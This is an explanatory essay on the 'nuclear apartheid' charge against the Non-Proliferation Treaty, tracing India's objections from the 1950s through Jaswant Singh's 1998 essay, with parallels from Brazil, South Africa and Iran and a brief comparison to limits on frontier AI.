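# "Nuclear apartheid": when limits on a technology are seen as protecting those who already have it

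## What does "nuclear apartheid" mean, and what rules is it aimed at?

"Nuclear apartheid" is the charge that the rules against the spread of nuclear weapons permanently divide states into a privileged few that may have them and a majority that may not. The phrase is most closely associated with India. Its main target is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970. The treaty has 190 member states, more than any other arms control agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *Timeline of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT)*. India, Pakistan, Israel and South Sudan have not joined, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving.

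The best-known statement of the charge came from Jaswant Singh, an adviser to India's prime minister, a few months after India tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. In *Against Nuclear Apartheid*, Singh (1998) objected to "differentiated standards of national security", which he called "a sort of international nuclear apartheid". India's delegate M.A. Husain had attacked "atomic apartheid" at the disarmament talks of 1967 and 1968, but over the narrower issue of nuclear explosives for peaceful uses, according to *NPT@50*, a study of Indian archives by IDSA, a defence institute in New Delhi.

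### The treaty, article by article

The NPT grew out of a fear that nuclear weapons would spread quickly. In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that a US president of the 1970s might face a world with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear-armed nations. The UN General Assembly had already backed separate rules for two groups of states in 1961, when it unanimously passed a resolution based on an Irish draft. States with nuclear weapons would keep control of them and not share information on how to make them, while other states would neither receive nor build them. A US government history from OSTI, the Energy Department's scientific information office, gives the treaty's purpose as preventing acquisition by "any nation that did not already possess them". The treaty was therefore designed to treat the two groups differently.

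The first two of the treaty's eleven articles set out its basic promises (UNODA, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*). Under Article I, each nuclear-weapon state promises not to transfer nuclear weapons "to any recipient whatsoever" and not to help any non-nuclear-weapon state make them. Under Article II, each non-nuclear-weapon state promises not to receive, make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons, and not to seek help in making them.

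Both articles are prohibitions, but Article I restricts only a nuclear-weapon state's dealings with others. It doesn't limit how many warheads that state may build for itself, and its ban on assistance does not cover help from one nuclear-weapon state to another. Diplomats call the spread of the bomb to new countries "horizontal" proliferation and the growth of existing arsenals "vertical" proliferation. Outlook India's *Inbuilt Bias* summarises the complaint that the treaty blocks horizontal proliferation while "legitimizing" vertical proliferation. The word "legitimizing" is open to dispute, since leaving arsenals unlimited is not the same as approving of their growth, but that distinction may not reassure a state bound by Article II.

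Article III of the treaty requires each non-nuclear-weapon state to accept "safeguards", a system of checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), on all the nuclear material in all its peaceful activities. The treaty puts no such duty on the nuclear-weapon states. India, Brazil, Sweden and several others wanted the same inspections for everyone, but did not get them. Instead, in December 1967 President Lyndon Johnson offered to open American nuclear plants to the IAEA, apart from those with direct national security significance. Over the next two decades, all five nuclear-weapon states concluded some form of voluntary agreement. The IAEA, short of money, inspected very few of the sites on offer.

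Article IV compensates the non-nuclear-weapon states by recognising an "inalienable right" to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, "without discrimination". All parties also undertake to exchange equipment, materials and information as fully as possible, with regard for "the needs of the developing areas of the world". But states must exercise the right in conformity with Articles I and II, and Article V shows what that limit could mean in practice. In the 1960s engineers hoped to dig canals with nuclear explosions. Because a device for digging a canal is also a bomb, the treaty reserved the devices to the nuclear-weapon states. Other members would get the benefits at a price that excluded the cost of research. Husain had used the term atomic apartheid for this kind of arrangement, in which some states own the technology and sell its benefits to the rest.

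The last rule, Article VI, concerns disarmament. Each party undertakes "to pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date", on nuclear disarmament, and on a treaty for general and complete disarmament. The first American and Soviet drafts had no such article, but non-aligned states, which belonged to neither Cold War bloc, pressed for one. The wording they obtained binds all members, including those without nuclear weapons, to negotiate, but it sets no timetable and no penalty. As Singh points out, the International Court of Justice gave it a stronger reading in 1996, declaring unanimously that states must also bring such negotiations to a conclusion.

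How unequal the treaty looks depends a good deal on whether Article VI, which covers disarmament, is part of the bargain. The Stimson Center (2018), a Washington think tank, locates the treaty's "grand bargain" in Articles II and IV, under which a state gives up any plan for the bomb and gains access to peaceful nuclear energy. On that reading, the nuclear-weapon states meet their obligations by sharing reactors and know-how, and the two classes of state can last as long as the treaty does. The Arms Control Association counts disarmament as a pillar of the treaty alongside nonproliferation and peaceful use. If that is right, the inequality is meant to be temporary and the five nuclear-weapon states have a disarmament obligation, though whether they have met it has long been disputed.

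### One date, two classes

The rules above depend on who counts as a nuclear-weapon state. Article IX(3) of the treaty defines one as a state that had "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states qualify: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. The date had already passed when the United States and the Soviet Union put it into their identical drafts of August 1967, so no government could rush to test a device in time.

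China and India show the effect of the treaty's cutoff date. China first tested on 16 October 1964 and India on 18 May 1974, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*. China's test came a little over two years before the cutoff, and India's a little over seven years after it. As a member of the treaty, China may keep its arsenal and has no obligation to admit inspectors. India could join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, which would mean giving up its weapons and putting all its nuclear material under safeguards. A state's status under the treaty does not depend on its population, conduct or exposure to attack. It did not depend on China's opinion of the treaty either, since China denounced it as discriminatory in 1968 but was still able to join as a nuclear-weapon state in 1992.

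Fixing the date makes sense because otherwise any government could become a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty by setting off a device, and the treaty would reward the act it exists to prevent. But it also means that nothing a state does after 1966 can change its class. Nine states are now known to possess nuclear weapons, and the treaty recognises five of them as nuclear-weapon states.

India tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, and Pakistan responded with its own tests at the end of the month. On 6 June, the UN Security Council condemned both countries in *Security Council resolution 1172 (1998) on international peace and security* and recalled that under the NPT neither "can have the status of a nuclear-weapon State".

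The resolution uses the word "cannot" rather than "should not". Singh replied that the status was not anyone's to grant because it was "an objective reality". The resolution was referring to a legal category and Singh to a physical fact, and the charge of apartheid rests on the difference between the two.

Each of the five nuclear-weapon states can veto a change to this dividing line, because Article VIII of the treaty requires an amendment to win a majority of all members, including every nuclear-weapon state and every member then on the IAEA's board. The treaty's members could also have set an end date when its initial 25-year term ran out, but in May 1995 they extended it indefinitely. A member can still withdraw on three months' notice if "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests in jeopardy.

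### What the word adds to "discriminatory"

Someone who calls a treaty "apartheid" is saying much more than that it treats states unequally, which a tariff or visa rule can also do. Apartheid, Afrikaans for "apartness", was the system under which South Africa's white minority governed from 1948 until the early 1990s. The law assigned each person to a racial group, and that group determined what they could own, where they could live and whether they could vote.

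The term also implies that the inequality is permanent. States can accept an unequal rule as a transitional step, and many non-nuclear-weapon states had understood the NPT that way. When the members met in 1995 to decide the treaty's future, developing countries in the Non-Aligned Movement feared that an indefinite extension would let the nuclear-armed states keep their arsenals forever without having to account for them. Indonesia and South Africa, where apartheid had ended a year earlier, proposed tying the extension to a stronger review process and a set of disarmament principles. Singh still thought the extension made an unequal regime legitimate "in perpetuity".

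The review process has offered little reassurance since. The Arms Control Association reports in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) that the conference that ended in May 2026 was the third in a row to finish without an agreed document. One obstacle was a sentence declaring that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons", which diplomats said the US delegation insisted on keeping. Iran, which the IAEA's board had found in breach of its safeguards agreement, rejected the sentence and protested that the text no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites. In those attacks, a nuclear-weapon state and a nuclear-armed state outside the treaty had bombed the plants of a non-nuclear-weapon state that belonged to it.

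The word "apartheid" also implies rank by birth. Under Article IX(3), a state's status depends on what it had done before the treaty existed, and that status can pass to a successor state. When the Soviet Union broke up, Russia took its place among the five nuclear-weapon states. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, where Soviet nuclear weapons had also been based, joined as non-nuclear-weapon states.

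The charge of nuclear apartheid is also about race, and here Singh divided the world differently from the treaty. The NPT puts Germany, Japan and Canada in the same class as Nigeria and Bangladesh. Singh instead separated states protected by nuclear weapons, whether their own or an ally's, from states with no such protection. In his account, the protected area runs "from Vancouver to Vladivostok", the American deterrent covers the Americas, Japan, South Korea and Australasia, China has its own, and only Africa and southern Asia are left out. The insult is the suggestion that some peoples are fit to hold nuclear weapons and others are not. If deterrence works in the West, Singh asked, "by what reasoning will it not work in India?"

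China does not fit this picture well, because it was a poor, revolutionary Asian country when it tested a nuclear weapon, yet the NPT recognizes it as a nuclear-weapon state. South Africa fits even less well, because its apartheid government secretly built six nuclear devices, then dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991 as a non-nuclear-weapon state. Race is therefore the weakest part of the charge as a description of the treaty's text, though it may be the part that best captures how the nonproliferation regime felt to New Delhi.

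### From the bomb to other technologies

The NPT gives legal form to a restraint norm, a shared expectation that states should not acquire, build or use a certain technology. Such norms often rely on stigma, a mark of disgrace attached to an actor for having or doing something. Stigma works only if others accept the judgement, which depends partly on who is judging. The five permanent members of the Security Council are also the five states that the NPT allows to keep the bomb. The Council's Resolution 1172 called on India and Pakistan "immediately to stop their nuclear weapon development programmes", while its preamble welcomed the five's "determination" to meet their disarmament commitments. By contrast, the pledge to "stigmatize, prohibit, and eliminate" nuclear weapons, which more than 60 countries signed around a conference in Vienna in December 2014, applies the stigma to the weapon,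 whoever has it.

Any restricted technology can create the same division between holders, who already have it, and non-holders, who do not. The case here is frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies build these models, mostly in the United States and China. If building them became stigmatised, governments in the Global South might call the stigma "technology apartheid", extending the nuclear charge to AI. The Global South is a loose political label for the developing and formerly colonised states, whose interests in AI differ widely.

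Two kinds of limits on AI are easily confused. Access limits restrict who may use a model or buy the chips that run it, and development limits restrict who may build stronger models. The NPT dealt with both development and access, barring development of the weapon in Article II and promising access to the peaceful technology in Article IV. An access limit takes away something a country could use this year, whereas a development limit has little effect on most countries at first, because few could build a frontier model anyway. But it may shut them out later, which is how a country like India saw the NPT in 1968.

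The nuclear comparison also fits AI imperfectly. A nuclear test happens on a specific date, so a treaty can set a cutoff. The AI frontier keeps moving, so rule-makers have to choose whether to stop everyone at a fixed level of capability, stop only those who have not yet reached it, or let the leaders continue under supervision. Each option can be justified by the same common danger, but those without the technology will interpret each one differently. For both the bomb and AI, the problem is to find out when a limit presented as applying to everyone starts to sound like one aimed only at those without the technology.

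## How did India come to make the charge?

India objected to unequal nuclear rules more than a decade before the NPT existed, starting with outside control of its uranium mines. In December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed an international agency that would collect nuclear material and share it out for peaceful use. India's first prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, responded in a parliamentary speech that ThePrint dates to 1954. He said India would limit its freedom of action along with everyone else, but not under a control "dominated over by certain countries, however good their motives". In the extract that the Permanent Mission of India in Geneva publishes, he says he could have understood control of fissile material, which can fuel a bomb. But Eisenhower's plan also covered ordinary uranium, and Nehru refused to hand India's ores and mines to any outside authority. He added that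 atomic energy mattered far more to underdeveloped countries than to developed ones.

Homi Bhabha, the physicist who ran India's atomic programme, took up the argument in New York in the autumn of 1956, at the conference that settled the statute of the IAEA. He objected that only countries that asked the agency for help would have to admit its inspectors. States with bombs would escape inspection, and so would any industrial state able to build its own reactors. An advanced country could even take help for one project, let the inspectors see it, and use what its engineers had learned in a second programme that nobody inspected.

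Bhabha also opposed a clause limiting how much plutonium a country could keep from an inspected reactor, because India meant to fuel later reactors with that plutonium. He won a softer clause, but safeguards stayed, and 81 countries adopted the statute on 23 October 1956. Goldschmidt, in *Les origines de l'Agence internationale de l'énergie atomique*, called the vote a major step towards world control of nuclear energy. Bhabha objected that the control would reach only part of the world. The dispute was still about electricity and inspectors, and he was not claiming a right to weapons.

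China attacked India across the Himalayan border in 1962 and tested a nuclear bomb in October 1964. On 10 October, six days before the test, India had written to the UN asking it to put "Non-proliferation of nuclear weapons" on the General Assembly's agenda, according to the *Disarmament Archives* of India's Permanent Mission in Geneva. India therefore helped to start the negotiations whose result it later rejected. After the Chinese test, according to Singh, Prime Minister Lal Bahadur Shastri began tentatively looking into an underground nuclear explosion.

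The government still publicly preferred disarmament to an Indian bomb. But in May 1966, after another Chinese explosion, foreign minister Swaran Singh told the Lok Sabha, India's lower house, that countries without nuclear weapons needed "some assurance from the main nuclear powers" that abstaining would not hurt them (Lok Sabha, *Nuclear Explosion by China*, 1966).

### Who first said "apartheid"?

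The word came from the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, which met in Geneva from 1962 and negotiated most of the NPT's text. The United States, the Soviet Union and their allies held ten seats, though France left its seat empty. The other eight went to non-aligned states, including India, Brazil, Egypt and Sweden. V.C. Trivedi was India's delegate in the mid-1960s.

By then the non-aligned states could use Resolution 2028 as a standard for the superpowers. The General Assembly had adopted it in November 1965, and one of its five principles for a treaty called for "an acceptable balance" of responsibilities between nuclear and non-nuclear powers. In March 1967 the Indian government told the Lok Sabha (1967) that it favoured "an early agreement" and would judge any draft by that resolution.

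Two months later Trivedi told the Geneva committee that "civil nuclear powers", meaning countries with reactors but no bombs, "can tolerate a nuclear weapons apartheid, but not an atomic apartheid" in their peaceful development. *Law as discursive resource* (Hamidi, 2019), a study of the committee's transcripts, quotes the sentence and credits India with coining the term. The catalogue entry for the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final verbatim record of the 298th meeting* (1967) gives the date as 23 May 1967.

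Other sources credit other people. IDSA attributes "atomic apartheid" to Trivedi's successor, M.A. Husain, citing the same 1967 meeting and another in February 1968. The 1967 attribution looks like a mistake, since Hamidi quotes Trivedi and the committee's records show him speaking for India that June and September. Foreign Policy In Focus' *Is "It's Not Fair" a Childish Response to Being Denied Nuclear Weapons* suggests that Jaswant Singh may have been the first to apply the phrase to weapons, in 1998, but that was 31 years after Trivedi did. Somebody may have used it before Trivedi, but his is the earliest use Hamidi traces.

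The sentence is odd to read now because Trivedi was saying that non-nuclear countries could live with inequality in weapons, which people later used "nuclear apartheid" to condemn. He said they could not accept a monopoly on peaceful technology, including nuclear explosives for engineering. Hamidi reads the contrast as strategic because it let India reject the treaty in the name of development while calling itself a peaceful power. Trivedi may also have accepted inequality in weapons only for the sake of argument, since he attacked the weapons monopoly at length in the same year.

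His choice of word made sense for an Indian diplomat. India had brought South Africa's treatment of its Indian population before the UN in 1946. Hamidi points out that at Bandung in 1955, Asian and African governments condemned racial discrimination and called for a ban on nuclear weapons in the same communiqué. The non-aligned states disagreed about much else, but they already agreed on these two causes, and the word "apartheid" connected them.

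### What Trivedi wanted changed

On 27 June 1967, ten days after China exploded its first hydrogen bomb, the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament met for twenty minutes and heard one speaker, Trivedi. According to the *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Eighth Meeting* (1967), he objected that other delegations kept describing the non-aligned states as wanting compensation for giving up the bomb. He said nobody wanted compensation. He argued that a treaty had to bind both nuclear and non-nuclear states because otherwise it would not stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

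As evidence, he cited an argument the Western powers had once made. British and French delegates had said in the 1950s that more countries would build bombs unless the existing makers stopped producing material for them. France then tested a bomb in 1960 and China in 1964. On this view, countries build nuclear weapons because others already have them, so a treaty that lets the existing nuclear states keep building gives their neighbours a reason to do the same.

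Trivedi also distinguished disarmament, which means getting rid of existing weapons, from what he called "non-armament", which means making no more. He wanted the treaty to require non-armament of every country. As a condition of signing, India was therefore demanding only that Washington and Moscow stop adding to their arsenals, not that they scrap them. He resented the hint that a country with such objections must want a bomb of its own. He said India's policy had not changed even though China had just tested a hydrogen bomb.

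The superpowers presented identical drafts in August 1967, and Trivedi went through them article by article on 28 September. The Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Thirty-Fourth Meeting* (1967) shows that India's demands were specific.

| Subject | The August 1967 draft | Trivedi's amendment | The final treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help in making weapons | Nuclear states may not help non-nuclear ones | They may not help each other either | As in the draft |
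| Making weapons | Non-nuclear states may not | No party may, from now on | As in the draft |
| Explosives for peaceful use | Off limits to non-nuclear states | Delete every reference to them | Still off limits, with a promise to share the benefits |
| Inspection | Article left blank | The same rules for all parties | Compulsory only for non-nuclear states |
| Disarmament | In the preamble only | A separate article stating the nuclear powers' "solemn resolve" | A separate article, binding all parties to negotiate |

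India won one point out of five, on disarmament, though other states had pressed for it too. It was also the point on which Trivedi had asked for least. He said a specific programme of disarmament would be ideal, but he recognised that the nuclear powers were not ready for one and settled for a statement of resolve. The article they eventually accepted went at least that far. In 1967 India and the superpowers were furthest apart on production, not on the vagueness of the disarmament clause, which is now the best-known grievance against the treaty. Trivedi wanted everyone to stop making bombs, and the draft gave five states what he called a "tacit licence" to continue. He said there was no balance between "a platitude on the one hand and a prohibition on the other".

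Some delegates had urged the non-aligned states to be realistic about what the nuclear powers would sign. Trivedi answered that if it was unrealistic to expect the nuclear powers to limit themselves, it was just as unrealistic to expect countries without nuclear weapons to welcome a treaty that made them less secure.

Trivedi again took his standard of fairness from the superpowers' own words. Their joint principles of September 1961 said that disarmament should give no state a military advantage at any stage, and that "security is ensured equally for all". He took this to cover states outside the alliances as well as those inside, and states next to a hostile arsenal as well as those far away. Hamidi also quotes him objecting, at an earlier meeting, to a world with "three categories of nations": those with nuclear weapons, those allied to them, and those with neither. Jaswant Singh's 1998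 essay describes the same three groups.

### The decision of 1968

The United States and the Soviet Union submitted a joint draft treaty on 11 March 1968, according to the treaty history by Shaker (2016), an Egyptian diplomat who sat through the Geneva talks. IDSA concludes from the archives that India had decided against signing before then. India still had to decide how to say so at the UN.

Husain, now India's delegate, wrote a top-secret memorandum on the problem on 11 April. Husain (1968), in *Note from Ambassador M.A. Husain, 'NPT and Security Assurances'*, listed four reasons India had given in public for calling the treaty discriminatory:

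- It did not stop the nuclear powers building more weapons.
- It had no real link to disarmament.
- It would hamper peaceful uses of nuclear energy.
- It imposed inspection only on states without the bomb.

He advised repeating all four, although he privately called the first "purely tactical". He also advised against canvassing for support, proposing amendments or leading any opposition. He thought India should mention the Chinese threat but not dwell on it. If India seemed to be refusing mainly because of China, the nuclear powers might remove that objection by offering better security guarantees, and Indians who wanted a bomb would have a stronger case at home.

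In April 1967 the prime minister's secretary, L.K. Jha, toured Moscow, Washington and London to ask what protection the nuclear powers would give India. The nuclear powers preferred to offer assurances only to states that joined the treaty, and they did so through a Security Council resolution in June 1968. *Telegram from Ambassador M.A. Husain, 'Non-Proliferation Treaty and Brief Answers'* (Husain, 1968) records that senior officials agreed India should object to tying the assurances to membership. They also agreed that if other states won stronger language on disarmament, India should vote for it and then explain that it did not go far enough.

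The General Assembly endorsed the treaty on 12 June 1968 by 95 votes to 4. India was one of 21 states that abstained. It complained that the treaty set no date for ending the growth of existing arsenals and dismissed the disarmament article as an "imperfect obligation with no sanction behind it".

The historian George Perkovich, whom Hamidi quotes, argues that by this time Indians had stopped debating whether to build a bomb and were debating whether to sign away the right to build one. The second question was much easier to agree on, because opponents of the bomb could reject the treaty for doing too little about other countries' weapons, while supporters could reject it for preventing India from building its own.

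### The 1974 test and the suppliers' group

On 18 May 1974, India exploded a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert and called it a peaceful nuclear explosion. The test did not breach the NPT, because India had never joined. The label followed Trivedi's argument in Geneva that a country could renounce nuclear weapons and still develop nuclear explosives for engineering. But Husain had told his own government in 1968 that the distinction between peaceful and military explosions was "scientifically untenable", and few foreign governments accepted it in 1974.

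Canada had particular reason to be angry. It had supplied the research reactor that produced the plutonium, with heavy water from the United States, on the understanding that India would use both peacefully. Exporters concluded that a buyer could use civilian equipment to make a bomb without violating any treaty. From 1975 seven of them, including the United States, the Soviet Union, Canada and France, met in London to agree on what they would sell and under what safeguards. They published their guidelines in 1978 and became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

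The suppliers saw this as closing a gap that India had just exposed, but to India it looked much like the arrangement Trivedi had warned about, in which countries that own a technology decide among themselves the terms on which everyone else may have it. India had helped to shape the NPT at Geneva, where all the states in the room could negotiate it, but had no seat in London.

The grievance persisted into August 1998, when the US deputy secretary of state, Strobe Talbott, was still asking India to adopt the group's guidelines and no longer "oppose or seek to de-legitimize" it and similar bodies. In *Letter, Strobe Talbott to Jaswant Singh (Draft)*, Talbott (1998) complained that India had sided with states that had "ulterior motives" for wanting weak export controls.

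### A test ban that needed India's signature

India did not test again for 24 years. In that time it proposed a treaty against using nuclear weapons (1978), a freeze (1982) and a phased plan for eliminating them (1988). Singh lists these, along with Nehru's 1954 call for an end to testing, as evidence that India had asked for equal rules throughout and that the nuclear powers had mostly refused.

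The dispute reached a crisis over the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996, although India had been the first country to ask for such a ban. Singh makes three complaints about the treaty. The ban came only after the five had carried out more than 2,000 tests and needed further testing less than a newcomer would. It was not linked to disarmament. Near the end of the talks, negotiators also added a clause requiring 44 listed states, including India, to join before the treaty could come into force.

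Singh calls that clause coercive and says it breaks the Vienna Convention on treaties, under which a state cannot acquire duties from a treaty it has not accepted. The legal argument is weak, because the clause did not oblige India to sign anything and even gave it the power to keep the treaty from coming into force. The complaint is stronger politically, because every government that wanted a test ban now had a reason to press New Delhi. The treaty also provided for a conference to consider how to bring it into force sooner if states on the list held out after three years. Singh says the clause came at the insistence of China, "the provider of nuclear technology to Pakistan", but Britain and Russia had wanted it too.

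India blocked the text of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in Geneva, where the negotiating body worked by consensus. Australia then took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it in September 1996 by 158 votes to 3, with India, Bhutan and Libya voting against.

Singh writes that in those talks India for the first time gave its own national security as a reason for staying out. Until then its delegates had mostly spoken of a fair rule for everyone, and the 1968 note shows officials taking care to keep China in the background. After 1996 India made both arguments, one about equality and one about Chinese and Pakistani weapons. Chinese disarmament would have removed most of the force of the security argument without weakening the one about equality.

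### "Against Nuclear Apartheid" as an argument

A coalition led by the Hindu nationalist Bharatiya Janata Party took office in March 1998. On 11 May India carried out three underground tests and on 13 May two more, which Singh describes as ranging from very small devices to a thermonuclear one. His essay appeared in the September/October issue of *Foreign Affairs*, an American magazine that diplomats and officials read. It moves between history, strategy and complaint, but one can set out its reasoning in steps:

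1. All nations' security interests are equal and legitimate.
2. The states that hold nuclear weapons believe the weapons make them secure, since they insist on keeping them.
3. These states are not going to disarm. The indefinite extension of the NPT in 1995 legitimised their arsenals with no end date.
4. Most other states in the North have the protection of an ally's nuclear weapons. India has no such protection, and it lies between China, which has the bomb, and Pakistan, which China helped to get one.
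5. India held back for decades, and this brought it neither disarmament nor protection.
6. The test-ban treaty threatened to take away the option India had kept open.

Singh concludes that the world must offer "either universal, nondiscriminatory disarmament or equal security for the entire world". Since disarmament was not on offer, India would provide its own security.

The word "apartheid" appears at the fourth step, where it refers to the gap between states that have nuclear protection and states in Africa and southern Asia that lack it. A reader who knows only the title might take it as a complaint about the NPT's two classes of state.

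Singh's map is rough. He puts all of Latin America under American nuclear protection because its states belong to the Organization of American States, though Latin American governments had banned nuclear weapons from their region by treaty in 1967 and never treated that membership as a nuclear guarantee. It is also unclear what would have satisfied him, because "equal security" covers two complaints, that India lacked protection and that it held a lower rank, and he never chooses between them. A reliable guarantee from another country could in principle have settled the first complaint without an Indian bomb, and India had looked for one in the 1960s. But it would have made the second worse, because India would have depended on a patron.

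For the second step, Singh borrows a premise from his opponents. Western governments say nuclear deterrence works, and he asks why it should work only for them. He does not try to prove that it works. His question is hard for Washington to answer, but it has much less force against someone who thinks deterrence is dangerous wherever it is practised, which was India's own official view for most of the period he describes.

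The fifth step in Singh's argument is the most relevant to restraint in general. He writes that India's moral stand "paid no measurable dividends", except resentment at home over discrimination. He promises that India will now show restraint in other ways, by ending its tests, agreeing with any country not to use nuclear weapons first, and joining talks on ending the production of bomb material. But "Restraint, however, has to arise from strength", he writes, and restraint that might be mere hesitation counts for nothing. A government that accepts this will conclude that it must acquire a technology before it can get any credit for not using it.

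The essay was also part of a negotiation. Singh had met Talbott three times since the tests, and Talbott's letter set out what Washington wanted from a fourth round: India would sign the test ban by September 1999, stop making bomb material, limit its missiles and tighten export controls. Talbott did not make joining the NPT a condition, although he reported strong feeling in Congress that India should do so at once. Two of the offers near the end of Singh's essay, on testing and bomb material, address the first two of these requests. The charge of apartheid therefore reached American readers while India was asking the United States to accept its new status and had concessions to offer in return.

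### Others who made the same case

Brazil had argued alongside India from the start. In *Non-Aligned Meeting*, a June 1967 report to New Delhi, Trivedi recorded the Brazilian delegate Azeredo da Silveira telling the other non-aligned states that an "exact" balance was unattainable. Silveira said the real question was whether they would sign a treaty that placed no obligations at all on the nuclear powers. According to Husain's note, Brazil was also the only country to back India on peaceful explosions.

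João Augusto de Araújo Castro, Brazil's ambassador in Washington and a former foreign minister, gave the argument its broadest form in "The United Nations and the Freezing of the International Power Structure", a 1972 article in the journal *International Organization*. He thought the NPT was the clearest case of strong countries turning the advantages they happened to have into permanent rules. The UN Charter had given the victors of 1945 permanent seats on the Security Council, and the treaty gave a similar privilege to the states that had tested a bomb by 1967. He also objected to the treaty's view of human nature, in which power makes a state responsible and weak states are the ones to watch.

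Araújo Castro's complaint was about rank and development, since a country that accepted the freeze would be giving up technologies it might want in thirty years. No neighbour threatened Brazil with nuclear weapons, and on Singh's map it counts as protected. Araújo Castro's argument is therefore easier to apply to other technologies than Singh's argument, which depends on having China and Pakistan as hostile neighbours. Brazil later changed its mind about the treaty and joined the NPT in September 1998, the month Singh's essay came out.

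South Africa, which experienced apartheid itself, has used the phrase as a party to the NPT. Lennane, in *How We Can Overcome Nuclear Apartheid*, reports that its delegation called the NPT regime a form of "nuclear apartheid" at the close of the 2015 review conference. Botes (2025), in *The UN's 80-year struggle with nuclear weapons hypocrisy*, an article on the South African foreign ministry's website, repeats the charge, with Israel's undeclared arsenal as a main example. In this version of the argument, the remedy is to abolish nuclear weapons. An opinion piece in The Moscow Times (2011) likewise argued that one standard must apply to every country and that the standard should be zero.

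Iran used the phrase for a different purpose. In September 2005 its new president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, told the UN General Assembly that some powerful states were trying to impose a "nuclear apartheid" by denying NPT members access to peaceful technology. Iran was then in a dispute over its uranium enrichment, which can produce reactor fuel or, taken further, material for a bomb. In another remark that year, quoted by Foreign Policy In Focus, he said nuclear apartheid meant that some countries were allowed to own the technology, use the fuel and sell it to others "for 10 times its value".

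Iran's argument is much closer to Trivedi's in 1967 than to Singh's in 1998. Iran could claim that the NPT promised it peaceful nuclear technology and that the states already selling reactor fuel were keeping the business to themselves. Unlike India, it could not say it had never accepted the division between nuclear and non-nuclear states, because it had joined the treaty as a non-nuclear-weapon state and said it wanted no bomb.

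## Was the charge sincere, and was it fair?

Whether India's charge of nuclear apartheid was sincere and whether it was fair are separate questions, because a government can make a true complaint for selfish reasons. Indian officials clearly believed that the NPT treated states unequally. But to count as a sincere opponent of the inequality, India would also have to accept an equal rule when offered one, even one that required it to give something up.

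### Building weapons while condemning them

The case against India's sincerity rests mostly on timing. In *India and the NPT* (2010), Leonard Weiss describes a "dual track" on which India built nuclear weapons while criticising the regime as discriminatory and proposing disarmament. Weiss had worked for Senator John Glenn, a sponsor of the 1978 law that ended most American nuclear trade with India, so he was not a neutral observer. But he published the article in the journal of India's Institute for Defence Studies and Analyses (IDSA), and he thought much of India's criticism of the nuclear powers was right.

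Weiss traces the two tracks back to Nehru. In 1960, in front of an American reactor salesman, Nehru asked Homi Bhabha whether he could make an atomic bomb and how long it would take. Bhabha estimated a year, and Nehru answered, "Well, don't do it until I tell you". Raja Ramanna, who later ran the weapons programme, remembered Bhabha saying that India should "first prove ourselves and then talk of Gandhi". These stories suggest that the men who made India's early objections to outside control also wanted to keep the option of building a bomb, though neither story shows a decision to build one.

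The overlap is much harder to excuse in 1988. That June, Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi asked the UN General Assembly to eliminate all nuclear weapons in stages by 2010. According to K. Subrahmanyam, a well-connected Indian defence analyst cited in *From Existential to Minimum Deterrence* (Kampani, 1998), Gandhi authorised scientists that same year to turn India's nuclear devices into usable weapons. The scientists made the bombs small and rugged enough for aircraft to carry and added systems to prevent accidental explosions, while the air force modified planes to drop them, and by 1990 India had a secret arsenal.

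Five years later, India told the International Court of Justice that such an arsenal was illegal. The court was considering whether international law allowed the use of nuclear weapons. India's written brief of 20 June 1995 went further than the question required, arguing that using them was unlawful even in reply to a nuclear attack. It added that, since states make weapons in order to use them, their manufacture "cannot under any circumstances be considered as permitted". That winter, India prepared to conduct a nuclear test. According to Karp (1998), in *Indian Ambitions and the Limits of American Influence*, the doubts of the prime minister, Narasimha Rao, did more to stop the test than American pressure.

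India's conditions for supporting the test ban also became stricter as the treaty came closer to limiting India. As late as 1993, it co-sponsored a UN resolution calling for negotiations. Rao said in October 1995 that India would support a ban only with a clear commitment to global disarmament, and in January 1996 his ambassador in Geneva asked for a "time-bound procedure". Karp reports that some observers suspected India of protecting its option to build weapons.

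None of this proves that the disarmament proposals were insincere. A government can prefer a world without nuclear weapons and still prepare for the likely case that others won't agree to one. But India's complaint was largely about hypocrisy. Weiss recalls that V.C. Trivedi, speaking in the NPT talks, compared the nuclear powers to a 17th-century Indian emperor who banned drinking though he was a drunkard himself. By 1990 India was open to the same charge, because it was secretly working on nuclear weapons of its own.

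*The search for a scientific temper* (2010) reads the contradictions more charitably. It traces them to India's mixed feelings about Western modernity, which anticolonial thinkers saw as a source of both material progress and destruction. They wanted the science along with a more ethical way of using it. This reading helps explain why India waited 24 years between tests, which a purely cynical account does not. According to Kampani, India had planned a test for 1982 or 1983 and had the option of testing throughout the 1990s. A government that cared only about rank would probably have tested much sooner.

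### Who wanted the 1998 tests?

Kampani asks why India, which already had a working deterrent, revealed it in May 1998. The government blamed China and Pakistan. But relations with China had improved enough for the Indian army to withdraw some of its mountain divisions, and two former prime ministers said India had faced no security threat when their coalition left office that March. The Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) had also decided to test during an earlier term in 1996, but that government lasted 13 days and the engineers needed 30. So Pakistan's launch of a new missile in April 1998 cannot have been the original reason. After the tests, Indian diplomats put more effort into winning recognition as a nuclear-weapon state than into arms control with either neighbour.

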